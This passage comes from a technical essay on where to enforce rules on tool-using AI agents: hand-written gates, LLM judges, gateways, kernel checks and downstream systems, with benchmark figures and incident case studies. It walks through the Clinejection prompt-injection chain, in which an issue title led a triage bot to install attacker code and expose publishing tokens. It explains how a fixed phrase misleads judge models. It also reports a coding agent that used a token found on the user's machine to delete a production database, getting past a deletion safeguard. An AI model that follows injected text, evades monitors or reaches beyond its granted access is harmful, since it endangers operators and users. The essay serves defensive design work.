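| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy fares (not among the final four) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
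| Reading a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate blocked 40 legitimate changes, and it was part of the set that produced the main result. When the researchers removed one gate at a time from the full five, success fell by 2 points without the cancellation gate and rose by 3 to 6 points without any one of the others. Differences that small may be noise, but the experiment is still good evidence for one well-written gate rather than for gates in general.

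A fixed rule gives the same verdict each time it checks the same action, even if that verdict is wrong. This leaves a record that people can use to find a bad rule, and anyone who had read the baggage gate's 42 rejections would have noticed the problem. Violations that a gate allows are harder to find because someone has to check the allowed calls too, and this audit covered only rejections.

Writing the rules by hand is slow, so several groups have a language model derive them from the policy document. Yu and colleagues studied the errors this can produce. Their model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two lookup tools needed to log in, so no conversation could get past that point. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could use any of eight tools that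 only read data, such as the one for checking a flight's status. Of 79 candidate rules for an airline, more than a third could not work as written, and only 10 passed all the checks.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that many policy requirements need only simple checks, and one of its examples is almost the same login rule. In that example, the rule blocks every tool except one for authentication. This works in that system but would make login impossible in a system where logging in requires any of the blocked tools, so a rule that worked elsewhere still needs testing against the new system's tools.

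Yu and colleagues used a test for this that takes little effort. They replayed old transcripts in which an unguarded agent had completed its task, and counted how many of its calls the new rules would have refused. One rule from their development work would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to. This test might well have exposed the problem with the baggage gate.

With the surviving rules in place, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). The guarded agent made only a third as many changes, but it was still doing its job, since the share of tasks it solved in every one of several attempts rose.

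### When a gate breaks

The gates in the airline experiment fail open. If a gate function crashes, the system records the error and lets the call through. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate work, which is reasonable in an experiment where a wrong cancellation harms nobody.

Letting an action run when its check crashes is harder to defend for a real airline, because code like this tends to crash on odd records, such as those with a missing field or an unexpected format, and the agent may well misread those too. The checks in *Think Before You Act* also let the action run when they crash. The paper reports that an early version treated an error message, "User not found", as a customer's record. That bug and others led the checks to report violations in 11.3% of correct changes, and a round of repairs reduced this to 1.4%.

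After two rejections, that system also carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it. The second rejection includes an instruction to speak to the customer instead of calling the tool again, but nothing enforces this. An agent that calls the tool a third time can therefore complete a cancellation that the gate has twice found to be forbidden. The limit keeps a faulty gate from blocking the agent forever. Sending the case to a person after two rejections would also prevent that, while still enforcing the rule.

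For cancellations, failing closed is usually better, because delaying a customer does less harm than losing someone's seat. But if the gate breaks in the last hour of the 24-hour cancellation window and stays down overnight, a customer who asked in time loses her right to cancel. A gate that fails closed should therefore record when each request arrived and evaluate it as of that time once the gate is working again.

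### What the record cannot settle

Suppose a customer has two bookings to Boston and writes "cancel my Boston trip". If both are eligible for cancellation, the gate will allow the agent to cancel either one. Errors like this are common. *Think Before You Act* examined 101 incorrect changes and found that 42 passed all of its policy questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy rather than the customer's request.

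Other terms need interpretation. A rule can compare a customer's reason with a list of reasons her insurance covers, but someone has to decide whether an airport strike counts as bad luck, the airline's fault or neither. Reddy and colleagues exclude such cases from their claims, along with anything else that requires legal interpretation or human judgment.

Sometimes a rule depends on a fact that is not in the system's records. In the airline example in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the database shows whether a customer bought insurance, but not whether she is ill, so the rules take the reason for a cancellation from what she says in the conversation. An insured customer who knows the rules can therefore falsely claim to be ill, although she cannot alter the records that supply the other terms in the cancellation formula. Human staff have the same problem, but they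 can ask for a doctor's note.

A gate that forces a fixed verdict on such questions can be worse than no gate. Zhang and colleagues also tried their gate on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent can recognise from free text when it is time to do something. Enforcing the gate's interpretation of the text made the 35-billion-parameter agent perform worse than it did with the plain transcript. Showing the agent an accurate record and letting it decide worked at least as well as either kind of gate they tried.

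### Which policies a gate can enforce

A gate cannot enforce some policies even with perfect records, because it can check past actions and the proposed one but not what comes next. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it before a violation can enforce only *safety properties*. These are policies that forbid something bad from ever happening, where each violation occurs at a definite point and nothing afterwards can repair it.

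To put this formally, let *P* be the set of action sequences that a policy permits. *P* is a safety property if every forbidden sequence *x* has a finite beginning, *x*₍≤*n*₎, that no continuation *y* can rescue:

*x* ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *n* such that, for every *y*, *x*₍≤*n*₎*y* ∉ *P*

The gate must then refuse any action that would complete such a beginning. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file and, if it has, refuse every attempt to send.

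A daily spending cap is also enforceable. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends the theory to agents with tools, and his version of the cap keeps one running total for each recipient and day. If the agent proposes to pay amount *v* to recipient *k* on day *w*, and the cap is *c*, the gate allows the payment only if

*spent*₍*k*,*w*₎ + *v* ≤ *c*

The gate can do this calculation before the money is transferred, as long as the date comes from a clock the agent can't change. Once the total exceeds the cap, no later action can undo the breach.

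Ray proves that no such gate can enforce the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate allows a payment and the confirmation never arrives, the agent has broken the policy, but the gate could not have detected the violation at any point, because the confirmation might still have come later. If the gate refuses such payments, it also stops those that someone would have confirmed.

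*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) sets out two requirements that correspond to the two ways of failing. *Soundness* means that everything the monitor lets through complies with the policy, and *transparency* means that the monitor does not interfere with programs that already comply. A gate that blocks everything is sound but useless, because it also blocks compliant programs.

Ligatti and colleagues also studied more powerful monitors, which they called *edit automata*. These can suppress or insert actions as well as stop the program. In one of their examples, passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket either before or after boarding. A monitor that can only stop the program has no good response when someone boards without showing a ticket, because the passenger may be about to show it. A monitor that can insert actions shows the ticket on the passenger's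 behalf, and it does no harm if the passenger then shows it again.

An edit automaton could enforce the payment policy by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. This works only if the delay makes no difference, but an agent usually waits for a tool's result before deciding what to do next, so holding the payment changes what follows. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if the monitor must pass on each permitted action before the next one, editing adds nothing for a program that may attempt actions in any order, and the monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor also can't insert the missing confirmation, because that would forge the customer's consent.

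The practical solution is to rewrite the policy as a safety property, such as "no payment without an earlier confirmation." The benchmark's airline policy takes this form by requiring the agent to list the details of a change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. Adding a deadline is of limited help. Schneider shows that a maximum waiting time turns a vague promise of access into a safety property, but he also notes that monitors cannot enforce every safety property. A gate can refuse a payment or stop a wrong cancellation, but it cannot make a confirmation arrive within the hour or make the agent carry out a cancellation to which the customer is entitled.

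A monitor cannot directly test whether a message leaks a secret, because that depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It has to enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on sending after reading, which also blocks harmless messages.

Ray's theory implies that no program can reliably warn authors when a rule can never reject anything, if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. The check is possible for spending caps and similar rules, whose totals only grow, as long as each rule compares a total with a fixed number and not with another total. Yu and colleagues found many defective rules, which is a good reason to keep rule languages simple enough to check.

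### Gates that ask a model

The airline's database doesn't record whether the customer asked for this cancellation or only asked about it. A model that reads the conversation can usually tell. Using one as a judge inside the gate lets the gate also check questions about meaning, but the verdict then depends on wording, on which model the operator uses, and on how sure the model has to be before it blocks the action.

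JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act*, uses Claude Opus 4.6 before deployment to read the policy and write three things for each tool that changes data: a list of yes-or-no questions, a logical rule that combines the answers, and a Python function that checks whatever the records can establish. At run time, the function does the arithmetic, and a separate model, Kev-27B, answers the questions by giving a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. It rejects the proposed call if the function finds a violation or the logical rule fails, so Kev-27B's answers can cause additional rejections but cannot overrule the function.

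The researchers tested the parts separately on the airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per task.

| Gate | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Model judge only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the code. The judge's extra four points amount to two tasks out of 50, which could easily be chance. When the researchers used a smaller judge, Kev-9B, the success rate with the code and judge together fell to 58.0%, lower than with the code alone.

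The researchers labelled 260 changes as right or wrong, and the judge, Kev-27B, flagged 32 of the 101 wrong ones and 2 of the 159 right ones. It raised few false alarms but missed about two thirds of the errors. The share of airline tasks solved in all three attempts rose for four of six agents and fell for the other two.

JevAct did better on a phone company's support tasks. Agents often give up on these too early, and the judge also checks whether they have tried every required step. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three attempts rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. But this gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may be due more to the simulated customers than to the gate.

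Ray describes the trade-off behind such thresholds between a judge's *miss rate*, the share of violations it lets through, and its *false-block rate*, the share of legitimate actions it stops. The amount of information a judge has determines the lowest possible false-block rate at each miss rate, and combining judges with the same information cannot lower it further. Making the judge stricter or more lenient only reduces one rate by raising the other.

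Even a judge with a low miss rate will probably let a forbidden action through if an agent tries enough times. If the agent makes *H* forbidden proposals and the judge misses each with probability *β*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*. With a miss rate of 5% and 20 attempts, that is 64%. A correct fixed rule refuses a forbidden proposal every time, however many attempts the agent makes.

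When Ray calibrated 23 judges to miss no more than 5% of violations, all of them blocked everything, partly because the test set contained only 35 violations. He then tested judges against prompt injection by having them screen a working agent's calls. A small judge cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the agent completed 18.0% of its tasks instead of 25.4%. A larger judge blocked only 12% of calls, and its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

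In another comparison of matched runs, the small judge prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present, because blocking one call changes what the agent tries next. Testing a judge on old transcripts would not reveal this effect, and testing fixed rules that way could miss it too.

Judges can also be misled by the text they read. When Ray added one short, fixed phrase to that text, without changing the instruction being judged, eight of eleven judges missed significantly more violations, an increase of 20 to 60 percentage points. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that this weakness is inherent, because some text can always mislead a judge that bases its decision on the content of an attacker's text. A fixed rule outside the model doesn't have to interpret that text. Their guarantee assumes that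 the rule is correct and that no action avoids it, and the baggage gate shows how much we can overlook by assuming the rule is correct. They also limit the claim to authorisation, since an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model, but only to fill in a fixed form about each proposed action, with entries such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Ordinary code fills in whatever it can determine by itself, and fixed rules then use the completed form to decide whether to allow the action. Because the form has a limited number of possible entries, a program called a solver can check in advance that no combination of them leads the rules to allow something they should forbid. This proof doesn't cover mistakes in filling in the form. If the model enters the wrong source for a bank account number,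 the rules will be applied correctly, but to false information.

In tests with four agent models, ActGov stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. Without it, between 3.1% and 6.9% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with less predictable tasks, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded with ActGov. Its effect on ordinary tasks varied by model. On AgentDyn without attacks, ActGov lowered the task completion rate from 76.7% to 60.0% for the agent running on DeepSeek-v4-pro, but did not lower it for the one on Qwen3.6-flash.

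A model drafted the rules behind these results using other examples from the same benchmark, and people reviewed the rules. When the researchers applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, still no attack succeeded, but the DeepSeek agent completed only 10.0% of its ordinary tasks. A company that gives its agent new tools can probably expect similar results until someone writes rules for those tools.

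## Where in the pipeline a check can sit

Even a correct rule works only on actions that pass through it. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page records that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent reportedly deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that kept its data with the hosting provider Railway. Customers who deleted a storage volume from Railway's dashboard, the website for managing projects, already had 48 hours to undo it. But the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent the request to Railway's application programming interface (API), which deleted the volume at once.

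Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the API treated the request like any other with a valid token. Railway recovered the data and then added the 48-hour delay to the API itself.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, states that where a system enforces a rule determines which operations the rule covers and which effects it can block. A rule can be enforced at four places between a model and an effect: the agent's own software, a gateway in front of its tools, the operating system, and the downstream system.

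### Inside the agent's own software

The software around a model, often called a *harness*, stores the conversation, passes the model's tool calls to the tools and returns the results. A gate in the harness runs just before the harness carries out a call, as the airline gates of Reddy and colleagues did. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness in which the model only proposes actions and the program that hosts the agent authorises them. They claim no formal guarantee of safety. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the gate is a *hook*, a function that the harness calls before each tool runs. The harness must wait for the hook's answer.

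A check in the harness has access to more information about the request than a check anywhere else. The harness holds the tool's name, the arguments and the conversation that led to the call, and it can record what the model had read by then. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a case in which an agent proposes an email to an outside address, containing text from an earlier tool result. Only a check with access to that history can distinguish this email from a legitimate one.

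Where the rule goes in the harness also matters. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested one rule in two places. The rule required a bank's support agent to verify the customer's identity before changing any record. In one version, code estimated the current phase of the conversation and offered the agent only the tools for that phase. The other version applied the rule at the tool call and refused any change that came before verification.

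With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent, unauthorised changes occurred in 4.4% of tasks under the phase version and 4.3% with no gate. The code sometimes misjudged the phase and let a forbidden change through as legitimate. When the rule applied to the call itself, none of the 467 changes came before verification. The agent also completed 49.0% of its tasks, compared with 20.0% under the phase version, though part of that difference comes from the phase version's limits on which tools the agent could use.

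Developers often don't put their strongest checks where they matter most. In 18 of the 23 agent systems studied in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), model calls that affect a decision had no stronger protection than other model calls. Many constraints were only requests in the prompt, including 268 that ordinary code could have checked.

A gate in the harness checks a tool call but not what the tool does while it runs, such as the steps of a script.

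Whoever sets up the agent also sets up this gate, and that may be a single employee. Cursor, Claude Code and LangChain each have a different hook, so a company that replaces its agent has to connect the gate again. If nobody reconnects it, the gate disappears without an error, as Bankr's block on Grok did.

### At a gateway

A gateway is a separate program that receives tool requests from the harness and forwards the ones it allows. A company can run one gateway for all its agents and make a security team responsible for it. The gateway's rules still apply when the company replaces an agent, as long as the new agent's requests go through the gateway.

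In *KedgeFlow* (2026), an agent submits each tool call with a signed permission. The gateway compares the permission with the exact request and rejects the call if a parameter has changed. It also accepts a single-use permission only once, even if two copies of the request arrive together. The gateway then exchanges the permission for the credential the tool requires. So far the developers have tested this only with a mock tool.

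Keeping credentials at the gateway also makes requests that bypass it fail, as long as the agent has no credential that the tool accepts. This would have protected PocketOS, whose agent found a working token on the user's machine.

A gateway has the full content of a request but usually not the reason for it. In the email case, it receives a valid token and an outside address. Without more information about where the request came from, it must either block all outside email or let this message through.

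### In the operating system

A program needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to write a file, start another program or open a network connection. A check in the kernel can therefore cover a script that the agent runs and any programs that the script starts. The machine's owner installs the check, and it stays in place if the owner replaces the agent's software. If the agent runs on another company's servers, only that company can install the check.

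Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a check of this kind called ActPlane. One of its rules stops an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit, even when the commit happens inside a script. ActPlane can also label any program that reads a file of secrets and then block it from connecting to the network.

The researchers tested ActPlane with 38 rules from real software projects on 190 samples of agent work, 114 of which broke a rule. It detected 77.2% of the violations, while three other checks that examined tool calls detected 34% to 40%. All four did about equally well when the agent broke a rule directly through a tool call. The difference came mainly from violations inside scripts and other programs. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed the agent's work by 1.9%.

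Detecting a violation often did not lead the agent to comply unless ActPlane also explained the rule. The agent went on to comply after 97.7% of detections when it received an explanation, compared with 31.4% when ActPlane returned only the kernel's generic refusal. However, the version with explanations wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted samples, compared with one for the version without them.

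The kernel's main weakness is that it works with files, programs and network addresses, while most policies are about something else. In its records, a $20 refund and a $2,000 refund appear as the same connection to the same address. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 projects and found that 73.6% of the rules that software could observe depended on facts about the project or the task, such as which command runs the tests. ActPlane therefore lets the agent write some of its own rules, which can tighten but not loosen the rules the owner loaded before the agent started.

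*Stop Means Stop* (2026) uses the kernel more simply, to block every network connection a tool attempts except the one to the gate. The kernel needs no information about refunds, because the gate decides whether to allow them. This seems a better use of the kernel for most businesses, whose rules are about customers and money.

### How much each position covers

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a request to a remote tool or work delegated to another agent. To compare the positions, they derived which of these paths each of eight designs would check, and counted them. The table below doesn't count results that depend on how the operator connects the parts.

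| Design | Paths checked, of 15 | What the check can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | Nothing |
| Plain gateway | 1 | Full content of requests to remote tools |
| Gateway, with direct network traffic blocked | 1, and 1 blocked | The same |
| The same, with local tools also behind the gateway | 3, and 1 blocked | Full content of requests to all tool servers |
| Agent's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
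| Permission system plus gateway | 5 | Both of the above kinds of information |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

A check in the kernel covers the most paths but provides the least meaningful information. Kernel records include unrelated programs on the same machine, so someone has to work out which entries belong to the agent. Five paths escape every design outside the kernel because their effects never pass through a point those designs check.

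Adding a gateway to the agent's permission system still leaves five paths unchecked, because the gateway checks requests to remote tools, which the permission system has already checked. A second check can still be useful, since it can inspect the exact request that leaves the agent's software. However, it can't stop an action that avoids both checks, and Toyoda and colleagues conclude that no combination of designs outside the kernel covers those five paths.

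Their table slightly understates the coverage of this combination. It lists two other paths as unchecked, although a gateway alone checks them in some deployments, and adding a permission system shouldn't change that. Combining them may therefore add a little coverage in practice. Combining the kernel with the permission system adds more, because the only path the kernel misses completely is a tool that works entirely in the harness's memory, and the permission system checks that one.

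Most of these counts come from analysing the designs rather than testing them. The experiments used 15 actions, which covered only four of the 15 paths. A script replayed the same actions under each design, with no model involved, and a separate kernel sensor recorded what happened. The gateways and permission systems behaved as predicted on the paths tested.

The kernel design did worse than its derived total of 13 paths suggests. ActPlane, the check used in this position, checked 7 of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message, because a kernel check covers only the operations its developers have connected it to. The derived total is therefore an upper limit. ActPlane also failed to load on two other kernel versions the researchers tried, so an operating system update may disrupt a kernel check that a change of agent would not.

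In its own runs, the permission system checked exactly the seven tool calls that ActPlane missed. Nobody tested the two together, but on these figures they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. A check means only that a rule was applied to the action, and the rule may be wrong, as the airline's baggage gate was.

Claims of full coverage are worth testing this way. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, originally claimed that its checks covered all 123 paths from an agent to the system. A new count found 59 paths, 43 of which had a check, and the paper now withdraws the claim.

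### The case for the downstream system

None of the eight designs puts a check inside the downstream system, which is where Railway made its change. An agent could avoid Railway's dashboard but not its API, because the API performs the deletion. A check in the API applies to every caller, whether agent, script or employee, so nobody has to list the paths by which a request might arrive. The downstream system's owner runs the check, and replacing the agent doesn't affect it.

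Much like OWASP, Google's Android Developers page *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* advises app developers that backend services should authenticate, authorise and validate every request a model triggers.

An older argument about computer networks also supports this position. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the ends of a connection. They described a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose gateways verified data on each hop, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But one gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, which the checks between gateways did not cover, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. Comparing each file with the original after it arrived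 would have caught errors from any stage.

The downstream system also has the most recent facts. An earlier gate may approve an action that is no longer safe when it runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads that a data snapshot is valid and proposes to put it into use. If the snapshot then fails a validation test, a check at the moment of the write can detect that it is no longer valid. Refusing every write to a record that has changed since the agent read it would be simpler, but it would also block the agent after harmless updates.

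Two checks that are each correct can still let spending exceed a limit if they run at the same time. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), a team has spent 9 credits when two operations arrive at once. Both checks read a total of 9 and allow the operation, so spending reaches 11 and exceeds the limit. To prevent this, the system has to check and update the total in one step, or reserve the credits beforehand. Either is easiest to do in the system that keeps the total.

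### Where the downstream system falls short

The company that runs an agent often doesn't own the downstream system. A shop can't add rules to its payment processor's software, and Railway's customers depended on Railway to change the API. The system's owner also has to consider how a check would affect every other caller. Deployment scripts had relied on Railway's API to act immediately, and their deletions now take 48 hours too.

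Different owners also choose different rules. Stripe refuses a refund larger than what is left of the original charge, according to its *Create a refund* page. Amazon Pay lets merchants refund more than the charge to compensate a buyer, up to an extra 15% or $75, whichever is less, so a $200 order could be refunded at $230. A shop that accepts both and never wants to refund more than the customer paid has to enforce that limit itself. If it writes the rule separately for each processor, someone may later update one copy and forget the other. Railway's dashboard and API had ended up with different rules in this way. Enforcing the rule in a single gateway would avoid the problem.

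The most serious objection to putting the check in the downstream system is that this system doesn't have the reason for a request. Stripe's refund form has an optional field for a reason, but the caller fills it in. If a customer deceives an agent into refunding an item that he never returned, the agent can truthfully enter "requested by customer". A wrong entry can also do harm, because entering "fraudulent" adds the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists.

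Saltzer and colleagues warned that their argument was "not an absolute rule" and that designers must take care to identify the ends. A refund has one end at the account that pays it and another in the conversation where the customer asked for it. The processor has reliable information only about the account. The argument therefore supports putting a rule about balances in the processor and having the harness, where the conversation is, check what the customer wanted.

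### Placing the checks for a refund

The invented online shop from earlier shows how to divide the work. Suppose that it takes payments through Stripe and Amazon Pay, and that its support assistant can issue refunds. The shop could place its checks as follows:

1. List everyone and everything that can issue a refund. Here, these are the assistant, the support staff and a nightly script that refunds cancelled orders.
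2. Build a small refund service that all three must use, and give it the only credentials for issuing refunds through the two processors. This gives the shop a downstream system of its own.
3. Write down each rule, the fact it depends on and the system that holds the fact.
4. Put each rule in the last system that has the fact and that the shop can change. If the processor already enforces the rule for every refund, test that it does.
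5. If only the harness has the fact, check it there and attach the result to the request. The refund service should refuse a request from the assistant that arrives without it.
6. Make the refund service check each request and reserve the amount in one step, before it contacts the processor.
7. Try a forbidden refund from every caller on the list, and confirm in the processor's records that no money moved.

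Steps 3 to 5 might give the following result.

| Rule | Fact it depends on | Where the check goes |
|---|---|---|
| Never refund more than the customer paid | The charge and earlier refunds | Refund service, because only Stripe enforces it |
| Return a card payment to the same card | The original charge | Stripe, which already does this |
| Refund each returned item once | The shop's returns record | Refund service |
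| Refund only within 30 days of delivery | The order record | Refund service |
| Trainees cannot issue refunds | The staff list | Refund service |
| The customer asked for this refund | The conversation | Harness, which attaches a record to the request |

The last rule can't apply to the nightly script, because there is no conversation, so the refund service should require an order marked as cancelled instead. The harness's record is only as reliable as the harness, so it should never replace the other checks.

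The rule about returned items is the easiest to get wrong. *Prevent Unintended Refunds*, a developer guide from the website builder Wix, describes an order of four items at $25 each. A merchant wants to refund one item but accidentally sends the request twice. The server would reject a second full refund because the total would exceed the charge, but it accepts the second $25 refund, and the customer receives $50.

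To prevent this, Wix lets the caller state how much it has already refunded, and the server rejects the request if the figure doesn't match its record. The accidental second copy still gives $0, so it fails. Wix suggests leaving the figure out if the caller has just looked up the current total, but this is poor advice for an agent, because a lookup doesn't stop one request from arriving twice.

Even when the assistant has to state the total already refunded, the server can't catch every duplicate. Suppose the first refund succeeds but the reply gets lost. The assistant looks up the total, finds $25, mistakes it for a different, earlier refund and tries again. This time it correctly states $25, so the server pays. Saltzer and colleagues described the same problem in networks, which can't distinguish a new message from a duplicate that an application creates by retrying. The refund service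 can prevent the second payment by recording which item each refund is for, information the processor doesn't have access to.

The shop should repeat the test in step 7 whenever it replaces the assistant's software or adds another caller. Before each of their runs, Toyoda and colleagues similarly sent an action that the policy had to refuse and waited for both the refusal and its log entry, because a gate can be running before it enforces anything.

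## Separating the request from the execution in code and ticket systems

Agents that read tickets and change code can send requests to a separate program with its own credentials, as the shop's assistant does for refunds. Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations, kept its ticket bot and its publishing credentials in separate jobs, but the jobs shared a store of files.

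### The unauthorised Cline release

On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. It stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. According to GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which reproduces Cline's advisory, the only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so this did little damage, but the same script could have installed anything.

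The suspected entry point was a bot that Cline's maintainers set up on 21 December 2025 to sort new issues (GitHub's term for tickets). The bot was Anthropic's Claude, running in GitHub Actions, which runs a project's automated jobs. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start the bot by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands. Apart from running these commands, the job could only read the code and write to issues, and it held none of the tokens that Cline used to publish releases.

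The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how an issue title could still lead to a release:

1. A stranger opens an issue, and the workflow pastes its title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude follows an instruction in the title and installs a package, which runs the stranger's code.
3. That code puts altered files in the project's cache, where GitHub Actions keeps files so that later jobs don't have to download them again.
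4. At night, the job that publishes test releases loads the altered files and runs them. This job holds the publishing tokens, so the stranger's code can copy them.
5. The stranger uses a token to publish a release, and developers install it.

The cache worked like the watched folder described earlier, because any job on the main branch could write to it.

Cline published test and production versions of its command-line program under the same npm package, so a token for publishing one could also publish the other. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but that rule applied only to Cline's own release process. Anyone with a token could publish to npm without going through that process.

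Khan demonstrated only the first two steps, on a copy of Cline's repository, where Claude ran the command in every attempt. He says he never tested Cline's own repository. The case that someone else completed the chain rests on a series of dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 January | Someone opens an issue on Cline's repository whose title closely matches the one in Khan's test |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in a way typical of a cache-tampering tool that Khan had published |
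| 9 February | Khan discloses the flaw, and Cline removes the bot within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to have working Cline credentials |
| 17 February | Someone publishes the unauthorised release |

The first entry comes from *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, a newsletter post whose author investigated the release with an AI tool. The post describes the issue as the confirmed entry point and concludes that the attacker found Khan's test in public before Khan disclosed the flaw.

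Khan is more careful. He calls the triage bot the most obvious route into the cache but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. He also only presumes that the same person published the release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also qualifies its account with "reportedly". The dates make the full chain likely but don't show that the token left Cline's systems.

The exposed npm token should no longer have worked. When Cline replaced its credentials on 9 February, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. It then checked a page that listed no active tokens, but that page didn't show tokens of that kind. Trying to publish with the exposed token would have been a better check, because a revoked token would have been refused. Cline also had plenty of time to respond, since Khan first reported the flaw on 1 January and followed up three times before going public.

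### How GitHub divides the work

In February 2026, GitHub released Agentic Workflows, which lets a team describe a job in ordinary language and have an agent do it inside GitHub Actions. Its designers assumed that the agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't, according to GitHub's *Under the hood*. A run therefore has four stages:

1. The agent reads. It works in an isolated container with limited internet access and can read from GitHub but not write to it. The tokens for the model and the tools stay in other containers.
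2. The agent submits requests. For each change it proposes, it calls a tool that records the operation and its arguments. Nothing on GitHub changes yet.
3. Once the agent has finished, fixed checks process the recorded requests. They drop operations that the workflow's author has not permitted, enforce a maximum number of each, and remove secrets and unwanted links from the text.
4. A separate job carries out the requests that remain, using its own permissions. To create a ticket, for example, it has permission to write issues.

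In the terms used earlier, the third stage combines a set of gates with a content filter, and the fourth stage holds the credentials, as a gateway does.

Holding every write until the agent has finished is a problem because agents usually need the result of one action to choose the next. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* manual describes a partial solution, in which the agent gets a temporary reference to a ticket that doesn't exist yet and can use it to add a comment or label later in the same run. This works because the result of creating a ticket is easy to predict. But an agent that needs to find out how users respond to a change has to wait for another run.

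Cline's bot needed to do little more than label and reply to issues, so it would have fitted this design well. But Cline had already put its publishing tokens in a separate job, and that was not enough. Separate jobs are isolated from each other only if the first cannot leave behind files that the second will run. GitHub's design addresses this by specifying what data each stage may produce and which later stages may use it. Cline fixed the problem more simply, by removing the cache from its publishing jobs.

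### Creating a ticket

Suppose an agent notices a test that sometimes fails. It requests a high-priority ticket titled "Triage: flaky parser test", with the body "Intermittent failure detected in CI" (the project's automated testing). The settings below follow examples in GitHub's manual.

| What the check tests | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | The agent may create issues | Passes |
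| Number of tickets | At most five per run | Passes, as this is the first |
| Fields | The agent may set the priority and the iteration | Passes |
| Length of the body | 20 to 65,000 characters | Passes |
| Duplicates | Drop a title that differs from another by at most one character | Passes if there is no such ticket |

The writing job then creates the ticket, adds "[ai]" to the start of the title and attaches the labels "automation" and "agentic". Another setting in the manual closes the ticket automatically after seven days.

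None of these checks establishes that the test is unreliable, and the invented vulnerability described earlier would pass them all. The prefix at least shows the engineer that a program wrote the ticket. Automatic closing removes false alarms that nobody reads, but it also removes unread reports of real faults.

The choice of permitted operations matters more than the checks on each one. GitHub lets an agent create tickets in Jira, another company's ticket system, and edit their text, comment and add labels, but not change a ticket's status. An agent limited to these operations cannot mark a customer's complaint as resolved. For GitHub's own tickets, called issues, closing is a separate operation that the workflow's author can leave out. The author also has to switch off unwanted operations, because a workflow with no configured outputs can still create one issue per run.

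### Merging a patch

A merge needs more conditions because other programs will run the result. Suppose that a customer has reported a fault and a developer has submitted a patch for it. The team asks an agent to review the patch, merge it if the project's policy allows, and tell the customer. The agent records three requests and makes each depend on the one before:

*review* → *merge* → *comment*

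GitHub marks merging by agents as experimental and carries it out only after "policy gates pass". The review requirements depend on how the project has configured the workflow. For this example, suppose the project uses the rule

merge ⇔ *tests passed on the latest version* ∧ *only permitted files changed* ∧ *no open objection from a reviewer*

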